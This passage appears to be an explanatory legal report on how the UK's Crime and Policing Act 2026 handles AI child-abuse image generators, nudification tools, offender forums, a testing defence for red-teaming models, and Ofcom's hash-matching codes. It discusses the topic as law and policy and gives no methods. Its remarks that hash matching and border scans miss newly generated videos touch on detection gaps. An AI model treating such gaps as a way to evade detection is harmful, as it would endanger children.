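- A person who only possessed the generator can show that they received it without asking and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.
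- A person who possessed, supplied or offered it can show that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was.
- Anyone can show that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. There are similar defences for the intelligence services and for Ofcom, the communications regulator, when it is carrying out its online safety work.

Someone who made or adapted the generator cannot rely on ignorance as a defence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and anyone sentenced to at least a year must also register with the police as a sex offender. The offence also applies to UK nationals and UK companies acting abroad. If a company commits it with the consent or connivance of a director or manager, that person is guilty too. Carelessness alone would probably not make a director guilty.

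### Applying section 72

Once section 72 is in force, anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model on abuse imagery will commit an offence by adapting the model and another if they sell it. A buyer will commit an offence by possessing it. The training images are already illegal.

The law is harder to apply to someone who fine-tunes a model for adult sexual content and publishes it, knowing that it will also produce illegal images of children. Prosecutors would have to prove that the person adapted the model *for* that use, and the courts will have to decide whether knowing about the likely misuse is enough.

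The operator of a model-sharing site commits no offence by storing an adapted model uploaded by a user if the operator did not know what the file was when it was uploaded and removes it promptly on finding out. This protection depends on what the operator actually knew, whereas an ordinary person who possesses the file must also have had no reason to suspect what it was. An operator who rarely checks uploads therefore keeps the protection until somebody tells them about the file. After that, leaving it up could be a crime.

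The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models specifically for abuse imagery. Section 72 contains no exemption for developers as such. Developers of general-purpose models fall outside the offence because they did not make their models to produce abuse imagery, even if offenders later misuse them. The same applies to developers who release models with weak safeguards or none.

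### Guides, forums and nudification tools

The Serious Crime Act 2015 already made it an offence to possess a "paedophile manual", meaning advice or guidance about sexually abusing children. Its definition of abuse did not cover making pseudo-photographs or prohibited images, so a guide to making AI imagery could fall outside it. The IWF found such guides in circulation in 2023. Section 75 extends the offence to guidance on creating these images, and section 76 creates a Scottish equivalent.

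Section 77 is aimed at people who run or help run online services for offenders. It covers providing or maintaining a service, moderating it, controlling access to its content, and helping people share content on it. The maximum sentence is ten years. The Home Office says prosecutors most often charge the people who run such sites with indecent image offences, and it wants a charge that reflects the seriousness of what they do. Prosecutors must prove that the person intended to facilitate child sexual exploitation or abuse, so a company does not commit the offence just because offenders use its service without its knowledge.

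Section 99 creates a separate offence of making, adapting, supplying or offering a nudification tool, meaning one for creating fake intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years. The section does not criminalise possession alone, so it applies to the tools' operators rather than their customers.

The test differs from the one in section 72. A court asks whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant was making or supplying the tool for this use. An operator therefore can't avoid liability simply by putting a disclaimer on the site. The operator has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to stop people using the tool on someone who had not consented. Unlike section 72, this defence gives companies that might be liable a reason to build safeguards.

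Section 99 takes its definition of a fake intimate image from an existing offence about images of adults. It should still help protect children, because a service that produces fake nudes of adults can often do the same with a photograph of a child. If someone has made or adapted a tool for images of children, section 72 is the more direct charge.

### What is in force

Royal Assent did not bring most of these offences into force. Under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, sections 72, 75 and 77 take effect only when the Home Secretary or another secretary of state makes regulations. The Scottish and Northern Irish authorities choose the dates for their own image-generator offences, so the law could change at different times across the UK. The power to create a testing defence took effect automatically two months after Royal Assent.

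| Section | Subject | Maximum sentence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | CSA image-generators | 5 years | Not in force on 25 August 2026 |
| 75 | Guidance on creating abuse images | 3 years | Not in force on 25 August 2026 |
| 77 | Online services that facilitate abuse | 10 years | Not in force on 25 August 2026 |
| 99 | Nudification tools | 3 years | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| 111 | Power to create a testing defence | None | In force since 29 June 2026 |

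The law firm DWF correctly told police forces, in its July guide to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, that only certain provisions had started. Some other firms wrongly implied that the whole Act would start on 29 June. Kingsley Napley (2026) wrote that the Bill would "take effect" as an Act that day, and Gordons' *Crime and Policing Act 2026 comes into force June 29* (2026) made the same mistake in its title.

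It is less clear whether section 72 came into force in the autumn. The government made a fourth set of commencement regulations in October. In November, Powell's *MOJ circular* listed several new pornography offences and one on detaining a child abroad as in force, but none of the offences in sections 72 to 80. The circular covered particular offences, not the whole Act, so section 72 could still have been brought into force separately.

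The delay matters because a new offence does not normally cover acts committed before it took effect. A person who sold an adapted model in the summer of 2026 could not be charged under section 72 for that sale, though anyone who still had the model when the section took effect could then be guilty of possessing it. Until the section takes effect, police have to rely on any illegal images they find alongside the model.

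Police can already use the nudification offence, and in October the Home Office published guidance for them, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). It is unclear whether prosecutors have brought any cases under the offence.

### Permission to test

Testing whether a model will produce abuse imagery may create an illegal image. The government memorandum published by UK Parliament described companies as "legally blocked" from such testing, or at significant legal risk if they did it. As a result, they could not tell when their safeguards had failed or whether a fix had worked.

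Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. These testers could investigate whether someone has made or adapted a tool for illegal imagery, or test whether an ordinary tool can produce it. The regulations may attach conditions and fees to an authorisation, let ministers suspend or withdraw it, and make it an offence to break the conditions.

The defence can apply to the image-generator offence as well as to offences involving the images themselves, so an authorised tester could be allowed to fine-tune a model to see how easily offenders could adapt it. This matters for open-weight models because testing only the released version would miss what users can do to it afterwards. Ministers can also change the list of offences as the law develops, as the government explained to the Lords in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*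 (2025).

The government had only proposed an amendment when Greenberg's *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery* reported that it had approved testing by charities and technology firms. Section 111 is now in force, but it gives a tester no defence until ministers have made the regulations and then authorised that tester. It is unclear whether they have done either.

### Should testing be compulsory?

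The Internet Watch Foundation welcomed the amendment. Its chief executive, Kerry Smith, told Greenberg that it "could be a vital step" towards making AI products safe before release. *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025), by the Christian charity CARE, also presented the amendment as a way to check safeguards from the start.

But permission to test helps only if companies use it. The IWF still wants testing to be compulsory, and the NSPCC wants a statutory duty of care. They argue that although careful companies will seek authorisation, a careless one can still legally release its model untested. Kamachee and colleagues found that developers of open-weight video models publish very little about such testing, which gives some support to this worry.

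The government has chosen to punish people who deliberately misuse AI and to remove a legal obstacle for companies that want to prevent misuse. This avoids treating the maker of a general-purpose tool as a criminal because of what others do with it. It also keeps control over who may create illegal images, which would be harder if every developer had to test. Yet in its own memorandum, the government calls continuous testing "critical" to reducing the risk. If that is right, it is hard to see why testing should be voluntary.

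If testing were compulsory, small developers might need an authorised body to test for them, and the UK would struggle to enforce the duty against a foreign company that only publishes a model online. Enforcement would be easier against companies that sell AI services to British customers. A duty limited to those companies would leave out some of the riskiest models but still cover many of the tools that people use without any technical skill.

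New general AI legislation does not look close. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). His preference concerns AI regulation as a whole, and the government could still put a narrower duty to test for abuse imagery in another bill. The IWF also wants the European Union to remove the "personal use" exception from a directive that the EU has yet to finish.

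### What platforms have to do

The Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces, separately requires search engines and sites that let users share content to deal with illegal content, including child sexual abuse material. The 2026 Act added a duty, in force since 29 June, to run systems designed to take down intimate images within 48 hours of the person shown, or someone acting for them, reporting that the images were shared without consent.

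AI chatbots are hard to fit into this system because they can make an illegal image for one user without anyone sharing it, as those on some companion sites do. The 2026 Act includes measures on chatbots, according to *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin.

In November 2026 Ofcom went further with new codes of practice, which set out the steps services should take to meet their duties. The culture department (DCMS) announced them in *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026). Pornography sites will have to use hash matching to find and remove known child sexual abuse material. Services covered by the Online Safety Act should also ban users who share such material and stop them from returning. The maximum fine is 10% of a company's global revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026).

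The department called these measures "new laws", while IBTimes UK described them as proposed. Ofcom had finished the codes, and the government was due to lay them before Parliament on 16 November. Either House normally has 40 days to reject a code before Ofcom can issue it, so the codes could not have been in force by early December.

### Why hash matching misses new videos

Hash matching, which checks files against a list of known illegal ones, works well against copies. Some systems can also recognise resized or slightly edited copies.

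A newly made video has no earlier copy to match. Someone has to find it and confirm that it is illegal before its hash can go on the list, and in the meantime a person with an AI model can make another. Even a new video of a child whom police already know will pass the check.

The same problem affects a border power in the 2026 Act, in force since April. Officers with reasonable grounds for suspicion can scan a traveller's phone or laptop, in about 15 seconds, for files in the police's Child Abuse Image Database. The Home Office accepts that the scan will not detect criminal material missing from the database. A phone that held only new AI videos would therefore pass.

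To find new material, platforms need other methods, such as software that estimates whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse, with people checking the results. The new codes appear to partly address this. Hannah Swirsky, the IWF's head of policy, said in the DCMS announcement that services would also have to take steps against "unknown" abuse material. The announcement did not specify those steps, and the only detection technology it described was hash matching.
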